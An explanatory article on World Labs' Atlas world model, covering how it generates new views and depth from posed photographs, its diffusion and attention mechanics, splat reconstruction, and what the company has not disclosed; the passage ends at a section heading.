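# World Labs' Atlas: Reconstructing 3D Scenes from a Few Photographs and Simulating Environments for Robots

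## What World Labs launched and how it described Atlas

Atlas is a world model, an AI model that represents an environment well enough to show it from new viewpoints or predict how it changes. It takes photographs, video or text and produces images of a scene from any camera position the user specifies. It can also produce 3D data that other software can load. World Labs, a company in San Francisco, introduced Atlas on September 1, 2026, and at first gave access only to selected partners. It opened the model to everyone on November 12.

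Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who created the image database ImageNet, cofounded World Labs. Oreskovic reported in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* (2026) that the company was two years old and had raised roughly $1 billion. World Labs (2026) describes its goal as "spatial intelligence", meaning systems that perceive, generate, reason about and interact with virtual and physical worlds.

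In the launch post, World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), the company listed four uses:

- Camera-controlled generation: from one or more images and a camera path, Atlas generates still images or up to one minute of video at 1440p resolution.
- Spatial reconstruction: from one to dozens of photographs of a real place, Atlas generates views from positions where nobody took a photograph, a task that researchers call novel view synthesis, along with 3D data for the place.
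- Space-time simulation: from the footage of as few as three cameras, Atlas can freeze a moment and show it from a new angle. World Labs put its robotics work under this heading too.
- Image generation: Atlas makes images and 360-degree panoramas from text.

Atlas does all four with one model. Whether it counts as generating a place or reconstructing it depends mostly on how much of the place the input images cover, since Atlas fills in whatever they leave out.

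"Simulation" is the most ambitious word in the list. On launch day, a reader in a discussion that johnsutor (2026) opened on the technology forum Hacker News noticed that time in the demonstration videos seemed to stand still whenever the camera moved. A World Labs cofounder, posting as jcjohns, replied that Atlas can handle some motion, pointed to the moving cars in a clip of New York made of candy, and said the company planned to improve this.

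### What Atlas delivers besides video

World Labs presented Atlas as more than a video generator. Suppose somebody photographs a kitchen from the doorway, from beside the sink, and from the far end of the table. An ordinary video generator can take one of these photographs and a written instruction such as "pan left" and return a video with a fixed set of frames. A viewer who wants to look behind the kettle has to request another video, and the kettle may have moved or changed shape in it.

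Atlas takes a camera pose with every photograph and every request for a new view. A pose is the camera's position and orientation in 3D space, given by three numbers for where the camera is and three for which way it points and how far it tilts. A user can therefore ask for a view of a photographed kitchen from just above the counter, facing the window.

To test how much this helps, World Labs gave Atlas and five video models the same starting image and camera movement, and had outside raters judge which result followed the movement better. The raters preferred Atlas in 75% of comparisons with MiniMax H3, its closest rival, and in 94% of those with Seedance 2.5. Atlas received the movement as poses. The other models don't accept poses, so they received a description in cinematic terms, and World Labs acknowledged that more elaborate prompts might have helped some of them. The test is good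 evidence that poses control a camera better than words do, but weaker evidence of how the models themselves compare.

The 3D data begins with the depth map, an image in which each pixel stores the distance from the camera to the surface seen there. In a depth map of the kitchen, the pixels on the kettle might hold 1.2 metres and those on the far wall 4 metres. A depth and a pose together fix a point in the room. If the phone was in the doorway, 1.5 metres above the floor and pointing level into the kitchen, and the pixel at the centre of the picture has a depth of 3 metres, then there is a surface 3 metres in from the doorway at a height of 1.5 metres. For any pixel the rule is

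p = c + s · R · d

where p is the point in the room, c the position of the camera, s the distance in the depth map, R the rotation that gives the camera's orientation, and d the direction, as an arrow of length one, in which that pixel looks out from the camera.

Applying the rule to every pixel of all three photographs produces a point cloud, a set of 3D points marking where surfaces lie. The countertop becomes many thousands of points, which look like a countertop from across the room but have visible gaps between them up close. There are no points behind the refrigerator because none of the photographs show that area.

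According to World Labs, Atlas fills the holes that remain in the point cloud and converts the result into a complete Gaussian splat scene, which a user's own device can display. Gaussian splats store a 3D scene as many small, coloured, semi-transparent ellipsoids, which a computer can draw quickly from any viewpoint. According to Contrary Research's *World Labs*, Christoph Lassner, a member of the company's founding team, had earlier developed Pulsar, a renderer that draws scenes from spheres and that laid groundwork for Gaussian splatting.

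In its launch post, World Labs listed point clouds and Gaussian splats as Atlas's 3D outputs, but not meshes, which are surfaces made of connected polygons. A kitchen made of splats can look solid, but a physics simulator needs a mesh to compute what happens when a robot sets a mug on the counter. One reader in johnsutor's thread called the model useless for laying out video game levels because levels need surfaces that players collide with. Another replied that software for turning splats into meshes already exists. Both had their facts right, so robot simulations that involve physical contact need at least one more step after Atlas produces the splats.

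The robot needs a policy, which is a program, usually a trained neural network, that turns sensor readings into actions. In the kitchen, a policy would receive colour images and depth maps from the robot's cameras and send back the arm movements that pick up the mug. Atlas can generate the colour and depth images that a simulated robot's cameras would record as the robot moves through a reconstructed place, but the policy has to come from somewhere else.

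In johnsutor's thread, a reader asked how Atlas compares with Genie 3, Google's interactive world model. World Labs cofounder jcjohns replied that Genie 3 takes keyboard commands and outputs only pixels, while Atlas takes poses and can output explicit 3D for game engines, simulators and visual effects software. jcjohns also corrected a reader who thought World Labs was betting entirely on explicit 3D, writing that many of the launch videos are frames Atlas generated directly, with no 3D scene underneath. The 3D data is a separate output and needs its own tests, because a smooth video flight through a kitchen doesn't prove that a splat or point cloud of that kitchen exists or that its distances are right.

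### Renderers, simulators and planners

People in AI use "world model" for very different things. On June 3, 2026, three months before the launch, Li and her team at World Labs published a way of sorting them. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* starts from a diagram that reinforcement learning textbooks have printed for decades. In the diagram, an agent (a person, a robot or a program) takes actions that change the state of the world. The state is the full description of every object in the world, including its position, velocity and other properties. The agent never has access to the state itself, so it chooses its next action from observations, such as the pixels from a camera. This arrangement is formally called a partially observable Markov decision process.

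World Labs classifies a world model by the part of this loop that it outputs. Renderers output observations, as pixels for people to look at. The company's examples include Genie 3 and its own earlier model RTFM. Simulators output state, a representation whose geometry and physics are accurate enough for people and programs to compute with. Planners output the actions an agent should take next, given an observation and a goal. World Labs illustrates the three types with a cup on a table. A renderer shows the cup from any angle, a simulator works out what happens when something pushes it, and a planner directs a hand to pick it up.

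World Labs considers simulators the most consequential of these and judges renderers' images too unreliable for designing a building or training a robot. The company has an interest in that ranking, since it presents its product Marble in the same essay as a first move into simulation. Even so, it sets a high standard for simulators and acknowledges that the standard is hard to meet. Geometry from a generative model can look correct but pass through itself or have the wrong scale, and a physics engine using it then produces meaningless results.

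In its launch post, World Labs said that Atlas "serves as a world simulator". Cofounder jcjohns was more cautious the same day, placing it "somewhere between renderer and simulator" in johnsutor's thread. jcjohns explained that Atlas renders consistent views of a 3D world and can predict explicit 3D useful for simulation. It is not a planner, because it does not predict the actions that would drive a robot, but its output can help train another model that does.

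How close Atlas comes to being a simulator depends on the definition. In the June essay, a simulator outputs state, and a splat kitchen with correct distances describes part of that state by recording where things are. On Hacker News, jcjohns defined simulators a little differently, as models that predict how the world responds to actions. A static splat kitchen does not do that, since pushing a cup in it has no effect. For tasks in which a robot handles objects, World Labs wrote only that Atlas "aids in building" a simulation. The colour and depth images for a robot's cameras are observations, so they are a renderer's output even though a machine receives them. The cofounder's description fits the outputs better than the launch post's does.

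### Earlier models, SceniX and AMD

Atlas combines two lines of work that World Labs had previously kept apart. World Labs' *RTFM*, a research preview of October 16, 2025, introduced a "Real-Time Frame Model" that generates video while a user moves through a scene. It runs on a single Nvidia H100 data center chip and builds no explicit 3D representation. RTFM attaches a pose to every frame it has generated. To generate a new frame, it retrieves stored frames from nearby positions and conditions on them, so a place can still look the same when the user returns much later, and the computation per frame does not keep growing. Atlas also ties images to poses, but it works on depth maps as well as image frames. Rubloff's *World Labs Announces New World Model, Atlas* also contrasts this use of depth with RTFM's lack of explicit geometry.

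Atlas was not as fast as RTFM at launch. In johnsutor's thread, a reader asked how long Atlas takes to produce a result from input images. jcjohns gave no figure but said the time depends on image resolution, the number of input images, the hardware and the desired quality. On November 5, World Labs followed with a post on exploring worlds interactively with Atlas, listed on its *Research & Insights* page as "Frameboy: Atlas in Real-time".

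The other line is Marble, an older product for making 3D worlds. World Labs opened it to everyone on November 12, 2025, after two months with a smaller group of users, according to the company's *Marble* (2025). Marble accepts text, images, video or a rough layout of boxes and planes. One sample prompt was for a hobbit kitchen with woven baskets and copper kettles, and a sample edit changed all the counters in a kitchen to black granite. Users can export the finished world as splats, a video or a mesh, the one format that World Labs left out when it introduced Atlas. The meshes come in a coarse version, called the collider mesh, for approximate physics, and a detailed version that matches the look of the splats as closely as possible.

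Marble was weak at reproducing real places faithfully. World Labs said that, given a few photographs of a location, it would create a world "inspired by" the location, with some of its elements. The company claimed that Atlas could reconstruct places faithfully, typically from as few as two or three images. It plans to build future versions of Marble on Atlas.

World Labs had also begun to move towards robotics before Atlas. On January 21, 2026, it launched the World API, which let developers' programs request worlds from Marble. The company said in *Announcing the World API* (2026) that these worlds could go into Isaac Sim, MuJoCo and RoboSuite, simulators used by robotics researchers. It argued that robotics lacks training data and believable test environments, and that building many different environments by hand is slow and costly. On July 21 it announced that SceniX, a robotics company,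 was joining it, because it expected the next advances in robotics to come from combining world models and learned simulation with feedback from the real world. A week later it published a post on R2S2R, short for "real-to-sim-to-real", which it describes as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies. Atlas launched six weeks after the SceniX announcement.

On September 28, 2026, the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in stock. According to Oreskovic, AMD expected the deal to close by the end of the year. AMD announced on November 16 that it had completed the purchase, as EconoTimes reported in *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team* (2026). Li became AMD's chief scientist, and according to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026), her team will continue its work on foundational models there.

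## How Atlas turns posed images into new views and depth

Atlas treats every task as a sequence of inputs followed by outputs. The sequence can hold text, images, camera poses and depth maps, and a video counts as a series of images. World Labs calls the design a "multimodal autoregressive diffusion transformer". "Multimodal" means that one model handles several types of data. "Autoregressive" describes the order in which Atlas produces its outputs, "diffusion" describes how it makes each one, and "transformer" is the type of neural network it uses.

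### Spatial context

A large language model (LLM) works from a context, which is all the text it has received and written so far. Atlas works from what World Labs calls a spatial context, in which every image and depth map has a camera pose attached. For three photographs of a kitchen, the context contains the pixels and the cameras' positions and directions, with one camera in the doorway and another beside the sink, facing a different way.

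Most people don't know their phone's exact pose when they take a picture. In johnsutor's thread, World Labs cofounder jcjohns wrote that ordinary photographs of one place still work if they overlap. When the same object appears in several of them, software can estimate where each camera was.

Users can also set the poses by hand, and then the images don't have to come from the same place. In one demonstration, World Labs put two unrelated pictures at different positions, and Atlas generated doorways, hallways and nooks to connect them. According to jcjohns, the team made the one-minute launch video in a similar way, by placing seven unrelated images in space and drawing a camera path through them. When Atlas reconstructs a real room, the result depends partly on how accurate the poses are.

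### One element at a time

An autoregressive model produces one element of its output, adds that element to the context, and then produces the next. In an LLM the elements are words or pieces of words. In Atlas an element can be a whole image or a whole depth map. If C stands for the inputs and x₁ to xₙ for the outputs, the probability of the complete output is a product:

p(x₁, …, xₙ | C) = p(x₁ | C) · p(x₂ | C, x₁) · … · p(xₙ | C, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

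The vertical bar means "given". Each factor is the probability of one element given the inputs and every earlier output.

If a user asks for a view behind the refrigerator, which none of the photographs show, Atlas has to make something up, perhaps a broom leaning against the wall. The new image joins the context, and the next view of that corner depends on it just as it depends on the photographs, so the broom should still be there. A reader in johnsutor's thread asked whether an invented chair would remain after the camera turned away and back. The cofounder said yes and called such consistency one of the main goals of the model. Another reader saw dominoes appear and vanish in a launch clip of falling dominoes. Conditioning on earlier images makes consistency more likely, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

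The transformer computes these predictions. It divides its input into tokens, which for an image usually represent small patches, and describes each token with vectors, or lists of numbers. It then uses an operation called attention to let each token draw on information from the others. A token has a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. To update one token, the network compares its query with the key of every token j that it can draw on and takes a weighted average of the values:

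output = Σⱼ wⱼ · vⱼ, where wⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(q · kₘ / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in a key vector, and the weights wⱼ add up to one. When Atlas generates the part of a new view where the kettle belongs, the photo patches that show the kettle should get large weights, and patches of the ceiling should get small ones.

A program can store the keys and values of earlier elements in a KV cache instead of recomputing them for each new image. World Labs lists KV caching among the LLM techniques that Atlas can use. In its post on RTFM, World Labs described the cache as the model's implicit representation of the world. RTFM draws a new view by reading from the cache through attention, and it learned from video how to write to and read from the cache. World Labs hasn't published how Atlas feeds the poses into this computation.

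### From noise to an image

Atlas is a latent diffusion model. Unlike an LLM, which picks each new token from a fixed list, a diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an image remains. Atlas does this on a compressed version of the image rather than on the pixels themselves. A 1440p frame has about 3.7 million pixels, each with three colour values. A separate network, called a variational autoencoder (VAE), converts between the compressed version and the pixels.

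World Labs named the specific method, rectified flow, but published no equations of its own. The standard ones come from Xingchao Liu, Chengyue Gong and Qiang Liu, who introduced the method in *Flow Straight and Fast* (2022). In training, a program takes a real image x₁ and an equally large array of random noise x₀, and draws a straight line between them:

xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · x₁, with t between 0 and 1

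At t = 0 there is only noise and at t = 1 only the image. Along the line, the velocity is the same everywhere:

dxₜ/dt = x₁ − x₀

Take a single number in the array. If the noise there is −0.4 and the true value is 0.8, the velocity is 1.2. A quarter of the way along, at t = 0.25, the mixture is 0.75 · (−0.4) + 0.25 · 0.8 = −0.1. The network receives the mixture and the value of t, but neither endpoint, and has to predict the velocity. Training minimises its average squared error:

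L = E ‖ v(xₜ, t, C) − (x₁ − x₀) ‖²

Here v is the network's prediction and E is the average over many images, noise samples and values of t. The 2022 paper writes the network without C. A model that has to match a particular kitchen needs the context C, so C is a third input here.

To generate an image, the program starts from fresh noise at t = 0 and repeatedly moves a small distance h in the direction that the network predicts:

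xₜ₊ₕ = xₜ + h · v(xₜ, t, C)

With h = 0.05, sampling reaches t = 1 after 20 steps. One large step would be much faster, but the result would usually be blurry because many lines from noise to images pass through the same mixture, and the network can only learn the average of their directions. At the start, that average points towards a blend of all the images that would fit the context. After a few steps, the mixture has some structure, fewer images fit it, and the direction becomes more specific. The possible images vary less for a view that the photographs cover well than for a view behind the refrigerator.

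The number of steps can therefore be chosen to trade quality for speed, and World Labs cites this flexibility as a reason for using diffusion. Liu, Gong and Liu reduced the number needed by retraining the network on pairs of noise samples and the images it had generated from them, which makes the paths straighter. World Labs says Atlas can use diffusion distillation, a related family of methods. It also mentions classifier-free guidance, in which a program computes the velocity with and without the conditioning input and exaggerates the difference, so that the output follows the input more closely. The company didn't specify which of these methods the launched model uses.

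### Three photographs and a request

Suppose the user with the three kitchen photographs now wants a colour image and a depth map from just above the counter, facing the window. Write P for a pose, I for a colour image and D for a depth map. The sequence is:

P₁, I₁, P₂, I₂, P₃, I₃, P₄, I₄, P₄, D₄

The user supplies everything through the first P₄, then supplies P₄ again before the depth map. Atlas generates I₄ and D₄. World Labs has not published the exact format, so this example assumes the order within each pair and that Atlas generates colour before depth. The poses below give positions in metres, measured from the floor of the doorway, and every camera is level.

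| Pose | Where the camera is | Right | Forward | Up | Turned | Attached to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P₁ | Doorway | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0° | Photograph I₁ |
| P₂ | Beside the sink | −1 | 2 | 1.5 | 90° right | Photograph I₂ |
| P₃ | Far end of the table | 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 180° | Photograph I₃ |
| P₄ | Above the counter | −1 | 3 | 1.1 | 90° right | Generated I₄ and D₄ |

Atlas first encodes the photographs with their poses. It then fills the place of I₄ with noise and runs the network 20 times if the program uses 20 steps. In each run, the unfinished image draws on all three photographs through attention. The sink photograph should matter most, since that camera faced the same way from a metre farther back along the counter. Finally, the VAE's decoder turns the result into pixels.

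Next, I₄ joins the context and Atlas generates D₄ from new noise. With C for everything the user supplied, the calculation is

p(I₄, D₄ | C) = p(I₄ | C) · p(D₄ | C, I₄)

The depth map depends on the finished image, so the outline of a kettle in D₄ can line up with the kettle in I₄. Atlas or other software can then combine the depth with the pose to place points in the room, which is the first step towards a 3D scene. If the user requests a fifth view, Atlas has both I₄ and D₄ in its context.

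Other tasks need only a different sequence. A text prompt followed by an image is ordinary image generation. Three posed photographs followed by three depth maps at the same poses give a reconstruction with no invented content. In johnsutor's thread, the cofounder described a mode like this, in which Atlas predicts a depth for each pixel of the input images and leaves out everything they don't show.

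### Poses, text prompts and keyboard commands

An instruction such as "pan left" doesn't specify the camera's angle, speed or stopping point, so a text-prompted video model has to fill them in. This is the most likely reason raters found that Atlas followed camera paths better than the video models did.

Google's Genie 3 takes keyboard commands instead of poses. According to jcjohns in johnsutor's thread, the model therefore has to learn how key presses, the state of the world and the pixels relate, and the user can shape the world only through a starting image and a text prompt. With Atlas, a user can also place a picture of a pantry at the end of a hallway and expect to find that pantry there.

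The difference matters most when the camera returns to an earlier spot. Each key press moves the camera a little from its current position, so after a hundred presses, a model without poses has to work out from its earlier frames where the camera is. An Atlas user can return the camera there by sending the same six numbers again.

The cofounder wrote that Genie 3, a competitor's product, has "no 3D whatsoever". That may be a fair description of its inputs and outputs, but a network can learn a good deal about 3D space from video alone. *Beyond Pixel Context Windows* (2026), a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, says more carefully that interactive world models typically lack a 3D representation, so they have to learn 3D consistency implicitly from data. Much the same is true of Atlas when it generates frames directly. In its RTFM post, World Labs called poses a "weak prior".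 They build in the assumption that the world is a three-dimensional space, but the network still has to learn what that space contains. The ICML paper's own system, PERSIST, builds in more by simulating a hidden 3D scene, a camera and a renderer, and the paper reports substantial gains in spatial memory.

Poses are also limited as controls because they only move the camera. A pose can't express "open the refrigerator", but an action command could if the model had learned what that action does. Users can still steer the camera by hand, because a program can convert key presses into poses with simple arithmetic. World Labs' *Frameboy* (2026) introduced a browser demo in which users steer the camera through an Atlas scene live.

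### Limits on context and speed

Context length limits Atlas much as it limits LLMs and video models, according to the Atlas project lead, who posts as keunhong. The comment, in johnsutor's thread, answered a reader who asked what it would take to combine every photograph ever taken into one spatial context and build a 3D model of the world. World Labs says Atlas can use "over a hundred" input images but doesn't give a maximum.

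The limit comes largely from attention. If every new frame draws on all earlier ones, a sequence of 10 frames involves 45 pairs of frames and a sequence of 100 involves 4,950, so ten times as many frames need 110 times as many comparisons. In 2025 World Labs estimated that a straightforward video design would have to generate more than 100,000 tokens per second to produce an interactive 4K stream at 60 frames per second, and attend to well over 100 million tokens to keep an hour of exploration consistent. The company judged this neither feasible nor affordable on the hardware of the time.

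RTFM avoids this problem by retrieving only nearby frames, which World Labs calls context juggling. The project lead said that the same approach suits Atlas, and that clever enough management of the context could make it possible to build the whole world. But a frame that is left out can't influence the result, and the nearest frames aren't always the most relevant. A photograph from across the garden may show the kitchen window better than one from the next room.

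Adding memory and computing power may not be enough to lengthen the context either. *Addressable Memory for Video World Models* (Wu, Elflein et al., 2026) studied models that keep earlier frames in a KV cache. When a video ran longer than those in training, the models could no longer reliably find the relevant frames, even though they were still in the cache, because the numerical code that marks each frame's place in time had moved outside the range the models had learned. Atlas also marks its images by position in space, which might help, but World Labs hasn't published how Atlas encodes position or time, so it's unclear whether the finding applies.

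A large context also slows Atlas down. In johnsutor's thread, the cofounder said speed depends on context size, resolution, hardware and the number of denoising steps. Each step runs the network again, so halving the steps roughly halves the denoising computation but lowers quality somewhat. The cofounder's ideal was a semi-interactive mode for trying out ideas, followed by a slower run for the final version.

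Frameboy, the November demo of the fast mode, streams up to 15 frames per second to a browser, which leaves about 67 milliseconds per frame. It runs a heavily optimised variant of Atlas on a powerful cloud server. World Labs acknowledged that this is "not cheap compared to local rendering methods", and described the alternative as waiting tens of seconds or even several minutes for a video. The accuracy results are for the launched model, a different version of Atlas, and the company gave no measurements of how much quality the fast variant loses.

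### What World Labs has not disclosed

At launch, World Labs published no paper, code or model card (a document describing a model's training, intended uses and known weaknesses), as Rubloff noted. The launch post doesn't say how many parameters (the adjustable values in the network) Atlas has, how much computing its training used, or where the data came from. It describes the data only as "a large diverse corpus of multimodal data".

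World Labs wrote that it had trained a series of increasingly large models, that each increase in computing brought new capabilities, and that it expects this to continue. It didn't publish the sizes or scores of the smaller models, so outsiders can't check how much the models improved with scale. The Frameboy post said that Atlas is "much larger" than RTFM and was trained on orders of magnitude more data, but gave no figures. World Labs hadn't published RTFM's size either, so readers can't use the comparison to estimate Atlas's size, even roughly.

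A reader in johnsutor's thread who identified as a World Labs customer suspected that the company uses existing 3D models as data, because a vendor of such models had named World Labs as a client in a webinar. This is second-hand and doesn't establish what went into Atlas. The hardware is also uncertain. In its post on joining AMD, World Labs (2026) wrote that the two companies had worked together since 2025 on training models and running them efficiently on AMD's chips, but it didn't specify which chips it used to train Atlas.

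World Labs' *Research & Insights* page has posts up to November 12 on Frameboy and the general release, but no technical report or model card. The release came with a web app and a developer interface, according to the Chinese technology outlet ifanr's *李飞飞最新世界模型正式开放，我用它一句话造出重庆山城* (2026). Outsiders can use these to time Atlas and measure its errors on their own photographs. But they can't tell from the output alone whether Atlas was trained on scenes similar to those it is tested on, which affects how well good results on well-known test scenes would carry over to somebody's kitchen.

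## Rebuilding a real place from a few photographs

A photograph records the direction from which light reached the camera, but not how far the light travelled. A mug 10 centimetres wide at 1 metre is as many pixels wide as a bucket 30 centimetres wide at 3 metres. The pixels alone fit either size and distance, but people can tell which is right because they know how big mugs usually are, and a neural network can learn to do the same. A photograph also doesn't show surfaces hidden from the camera, such as the back of the mug or the floor behind a refrigerator.

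A second photograph from a different spot settles the depth of anything that both pictures show. When two cameras stand side by side and face the same way, a point appears farther to the left in the right-hand camera's picture. The shift in pixels is

shift = f · B / Z

where B is the distance between the cameras, Z is the depth of the point, and f is the focal length in pixels, which describes how strongly the lens magnifies. Take a focal length of 1,000 pixels, cameras 10 centimetres apart and a cupboard handle 4 metres away. The handle shifts by 25 pixels. If software measures 24 instead, it puts the handle at 4.17 metres, which is 17 centimetres too far. With the cameras 1 metre apart the shift is 250 pixels, and the same one-pixel mistake costs less than 2 centimetres.

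Photographs taken from spots far apart therefore give more accurate distances, but they share less of the scene, and the handle looks different in each, so software has more trouble finding it in both. Hundreds of photographs will include some taken close together and some taken far apart, but someone who takes only three has to compromise between accurate distances and easy matching.

Older methods needed hundreds of photographs. Photogrammetry, the traditional way to measure places from photographs, matches points between overlapping pictures. According to *Pi-GS* (2026), it works well on textured, opaque surfaces but struggles with transparent materials and pictures that barely overlap. A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a network trained on a single scene to return the colour and density at any point in it. According to *GAPS* (2026), it also needs many closely spaced views. Ordinary Gaussian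 splatting adjusts splats until the rendered scene matches the photographs, so it has nothing to match in areas that no photograph shows. Vuong, Ramanan and Narasimhan (2026) write in *FixAnything* that with few pictures, NeRFs produce fog and splats produce "floaters", stray blobs hanging in the air.

*Sparse-View 3D Reconstruction*, a survey by Younis and Cheng (2025), describes reconstructing a scene from a few photographs as inherently ambiguous. Diffusion models reduce the ambiguity by predicting likely shapes and textures based on their training data. Atlas takes this approach, so it fills in a poorly photographed corner with a likely version that may not match the real one.

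### Finding the cameras

Reconstruction begins with the camera poses. The standard procedure is structure-from-motion, which *VGGT* (2025) divides into image matching, triangulation and bundle adjustment. In the kitchen, a program first looks for distinctive spots, such as a corner of the window frame, that appear in more than one photograph. It then triangulates each spot by working out where the lines of sight from the cameras cross. Bundle adjustment finally shifts all the poses and points together to make this sum as small as possible:

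E = Σᵢⱼ ‖ uᵢⱼ − π(Pᵢ, Xⱼ) ‖²

Here uᵢⱼ is the pixel where photograph i shows spot j, and π(Pᵢ, Xⱼ) is the pixel where a point at position Xⱼ would appear to a camera with pose Pᵢ. If the estimated window corner lands 3 pixels from where the sink photograph shows it, that error adds 3² = 9 to the sum.

The program needs the camera poses to locate points in the scene, but it has to work out those poses from the same points. Younis and Cheng call this a chicken-and-egg problem that becomes particularly severe with few images. With 200 photographs, the correct matches can outweigh a false one, but with three, a few false matches on repeating floor tiles could shift a camera's estimated orientation by several degrees and misplace everything it photographed. Newer methods estimate poses and geometry together or skip separate pose estimation, but World Labs doesn't say in its launch post what Atlas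 relies on for a user's own pictures.

Even perfect matches don't determine the size of the place. If every distance in the kitchen doubled, including the distances between the cameras, all three photographs would look the same, which is why a good doll's house can pass for a real one in a picture. One known length, such as the width of the refrigerator, fixes the scale. In johnsutor's thread, one reader asked whether Atlas could reproduce exact dimensions, for walls of 8 by 5 feet hung with paintings of known sizes. Another asked whether it could replace photogrammetry when accuracy matters, but neither got a reply.

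### From a pixel to a point in the room

Atlas then predicts a depth map for each photograph. A model that estimates depth from one picture has the mug-and-bucket problem, and *G4Splat* (2025) identifies this uncertainty about scale as the reason such estimates can't reliably guide a reconstruction. Atlas also has the other photographs and their poses in its context, and these can determine the depth wherever the pictures overlap. If only one photograph shows a surface, Atlas estimates its depth from what the network learned in training.

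Two formulas turn a pixel and its depth into a position relative to the camera:

X = (u − u₀) · Z / f

Y = (v − v₀) · Z / f

The pixel is in column u and row v, and the centre of the picture is at column u₀ and row v₀. Z is the point's depth, measured straight ahead from the camera. X is the point's distance to the right of the camera's axis, and Y is its distance below the axis.

Suppose the doorway photograph has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and shows a bowl at the far end of the table. The bowl is 200 pixels to the right of the image's centre and 150 pixels below it, at a depth of 4 metres. It is 200 · 4 / 1,000 = 0.8 metres to the right of the camera and 150 · 4 / 1,000 = 0.6 metres below it. The camera was 1.5 metres above the floor, so the bowl's height above the floor is 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9 metres.

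The bowl is about 4.12 metres from the camera in a straight line, slightly more than its depth of 4 metres. The rule p = c + s · R · d uses the straight-line distance as s and gives the same point. A depth map can contain either distance, and software that reads one as the other will reconstruct flat walls as curved.

The sink camera stood 1 metre to the left of the doorway and 2 metres into the room, facing right. From there the bowl should be 1.8 metres ahead and 2 metres to the left. If the second depth map also gives 1.8 metres, the two bowls coincide. If it gives 2 metres, a second bowl appears about 30 centimetres from the first. Merging the points then means averaging the two, discarding one or leaving a double image.

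### Missing views, merged points and splats

After this step, the point cloud covers only what the photographs show. To fill in the rest, Atlas generates images and depth maps from new poses, perhaps one looking down behind the refrigerator. The same formulas then turn those pixels into points.

Adding generated views can make a reconstruction worse. *GaMO* (2025) reports that using images from a diffusion model to increase the total from 3 views to 13 worsened the results on two standard measures of image similarity. The generated images were slightly inconsistent with each other and with the photographs, and the inconsistencies became more prominent as the views overlapped more. This finding comes from models other than Atlas, which conditions every new image on the earlier ones. That should reduce the inconsistencies, but World Labs gave no measurements of how the splats change as Atlas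 adds views.

Merging can also make a passing error permanent. *World Reconstruction From Inconsistent Views* (2026) describes a generated video in which a street lamp appeared when the camera returned to an area it had already shown. The reconstruction method assumed a single static world, so it built the lamp into the 3D scene, making it visible even from the viewpoint that originally had no lamp.

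The last step converts the points to splats. Each splat has a centre μ, a colour c, a peak opacity o and a matrix S that describes how far the ellipsoid stretches in each direction. Its opacity fades smoothly away from the centre:

α(x) = o · exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ))

To colour one pixel of a new view, a program takes the splats along that line of sight, from front to back, and blends them:

colour = c₁α₁ + c₂α₂(1 − α₁) + c₃α₃(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) + …

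If a splat on the kettle has an opacity of 0.9 at that pixel and a splat on the wall behind it has 0.8, the kettle contributes 90% of the colour and the wall contributes 80% of the remaining 10%, or 8%. Because the splats have width and overlap, they fill the gaps that a point cloud of the countertop shows up close.

Ordinary splatting starts from the sparse points produced by structure-from-motion. *HBSplat* (2025) lists this dependence among the method's main weaknesses when there are few photographs. *Pi-GS* starts from a dense predicted point cloud instead. Atlas also goes from predicted depth to splats, but World Labs hasn't explained whether the model outputs the splats' shapes and opacities directly or a separate program fits them to the images.

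### Observed-only and completed reconstruction

A reader in johnsutor's thread asked whether Atlas could leave the gaps between the photographed parts of a large area hidden, like the "fog of war" over unexplored parts of a video game map, or would make up what lay there. World Labs cofounder jcjohns answered that it can do either.

In the observed-only mode, Atlas stops after producing depth maps for the input photographs, so the space behind the refrigerator stays empty. *ReconPlusGen* (2026) calls such methods "observation-bounded" and counts this as a shortcoming because the resulting objects are incomplete. But it's an advantage for anyone who needs to know what was actually photographed.

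In the completion mode, Atlas also generates the unseen parts and joins everything into one coherent place. The result depends partly on the random noise from which each image is generated. *ReconPlusGen* notes that diffusion models conditioned in this way can vary substantially from one sample to the next. One run might put a broom behind the refrigerator and another a rubbish bin, and both would fit the three photographs. Repeating the run is an easy way to find some of the guesses, because differing versions of the same part can't all be right. But parts that stay the same may still be wrong, for example if the model strongly tends to put brooms behind refrigerators.

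Observed-only results can contain errors too. Atlas still predicts the distance to every visible surface, so it may put a glass door or a shiny kettle in the wrong place even though it has added nothing to the room.

### The garden and the Stanford campus

In its clearest demonstration, World Labs gave Atlas photographs of one property, one at a time. Atlas first generated an aerial view from one ground-level photograph of a garden. The garden matched the photograph, but Atlas invented everything around it. After World Labs added a photograph of the cottage next to the garden, the new aerial view showed both correctly, but Atlas still invented the house to the left. World Labs then added a third photograph, of the main house, and described the entire scene as accurate.

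Each new photograph in this series shows which parts of the previous version were made up. Without the later photographs, someone who had never visited the property would have had no reason to doubt the first version of the house.

The other example is Stanford University's Main Quad, which World Labs reconstructed from ground-level photographs, starting with two and building up to twenty-five. The sequence began at the grassy main entrance and ended with the mosaics on the front of Memorial Church. Atlas then generated camera paths far above the campus. The new views are impressive, but photographs from the ground show little of a roof and almost nothing on top of a flat one, so Atlas must have filled in some of the aerial views even with all twenty-five pictures. World Labs published no measurements for the campus or the garden.

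Two more demonstrations produced explicit 3D. From one image, Atlas generated new views and their depths together, which became a full splat scene. From a video of a real space, it predicted the depth of every frame and combined the frames into a point cloud. Pose estimation is easier with video because neighbouring frames overlap almost completely. World Labs also reconstructed two large environments for simulated robots, each from 24 frames of phone video.

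World Labs says Atlas can produce faithful results from two or three images, but it advises users who want an exact copy of a place to add more. In its launch thread, *Introducing Atlas* (2026), the company wrote of the model that "the more it sees, the less it imagines". Atlas has room for over a hundred images, and the Viewfinder tool released in November accepts up to 64, according to ifanr.

Accuracy depends more on what the photographs cover than on how many there are. Ten photographs from the same doorway improve the estimated distances to the table but reveal nothing new about the back of the refrigerator. Two or three may be enough for a garden corner or one side of a room, but they can't be enough for a campus, for which World Labs used up to twenty-five. Its test scores for visible surfaces support the claim that a few images can give accurate results, but they don't measure how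 often the unseen parts of a generated house resemble the real ones.

### When photographs don't overlap
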